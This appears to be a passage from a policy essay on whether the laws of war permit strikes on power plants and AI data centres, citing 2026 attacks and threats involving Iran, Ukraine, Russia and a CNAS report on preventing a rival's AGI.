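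A plant that supplies both an air base and a city can meet those conditions. Even then, the attacker may not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least. An attacker who could stop a cluster by disabling its own substation could not lawfully black out the region instead.

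Two bodies have applied these rules to electricity with different results. In 2005 a majority of a claims commission set up by Eritrea and Ethiopia found that Ethiopia had lawfully bombed a new Eritrean power station at Hirgigo. They thought power stations usually matter enough to a country's war effort to be military targets, and the Pentagon's position in its law-of-war manual is similar.

In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over the campaign against Ukraine's grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive, even where a site might have been a lawful target. These accusations have not been tested at trial, but they suggest that a campaign against a whole grid is much harder to defend than a strike on one plant. Attacking a reactor to cut off a cluster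 would be particularly hard to justify, because the Protocol gives nuclear power stations special protection on the grounds that an attack could release radiation.

The law on data centres is less settled. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) argues that they can no longer claim to be neutral commercial infrastructure once they do military work. The legal test is stricter, because a site must contribute to military action and attacking it must bring a military advantage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards hit Amazon's site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. If so, the site may have contributed to military action. But the strike would bring little military advantage if the armed forces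 could move their work to another region, as most of Amazon's customers did.

The legal case for attacking a cluster that only trains a commercial model is even weaker, because the cluster does not yet serve any military. An attacker would have to rely on the cluster's purpose, meaning its intended future use, and would need evidence of the owner's plans. The United States defines military targets more broadly than most governments and includes objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, even economic ones. An adversary could use the same reasoning to justify attacking the American AI industry.

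The Protocol also requires defenders to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as they can. A government that expects its armed forces to depend on a cluster therefore has a legal as well as a strategic reason to build it in a remote place.

### What the threats of 2026 changed

No government is known to have threatened a cluster to stop a training run. The events of 2026 can show only whether threats and attacks on AI infrastructure changed anyone's plans.

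Iran's April threat against Stargate UAE and regional power plants did not stop the United States from attacking Iranian power infrastructure in July, though it may have delayed the decision.

Investors have been cautious but have not left the region. According to the Modern War Institute, money is still flowing to Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments are committing to data centres of several gigawatts. The UAE's redesign of its campus after the attacks changes how it plans to build more than whether it will build. Dispersed, underground sites would be harder to attack, whereas MAIM requires them to be vulnerable.

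Data centres have since become targets on both sides of two wars. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* mentions a March strike on a Tehran data centre linked to an Iranian bank, and calls for an American policy to deter such attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own. Each country attacked the other's data centres despite having its own to lose. But they were already at war, so they had much less to fear from escalation than the United States and China would.

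Planning for sabotage has moved into mainstream American policy debate. In August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes urges Washington to rehearse the circumstances in which it would act to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* quotes him warning that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

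China.com's military channel ran a headline about the report that focused on the strikes and included the words "utterly reckless." Stokes had also recommended diplomatic channels with China, and noted that the two countries' leaders had agreed in May to set one up for AI.
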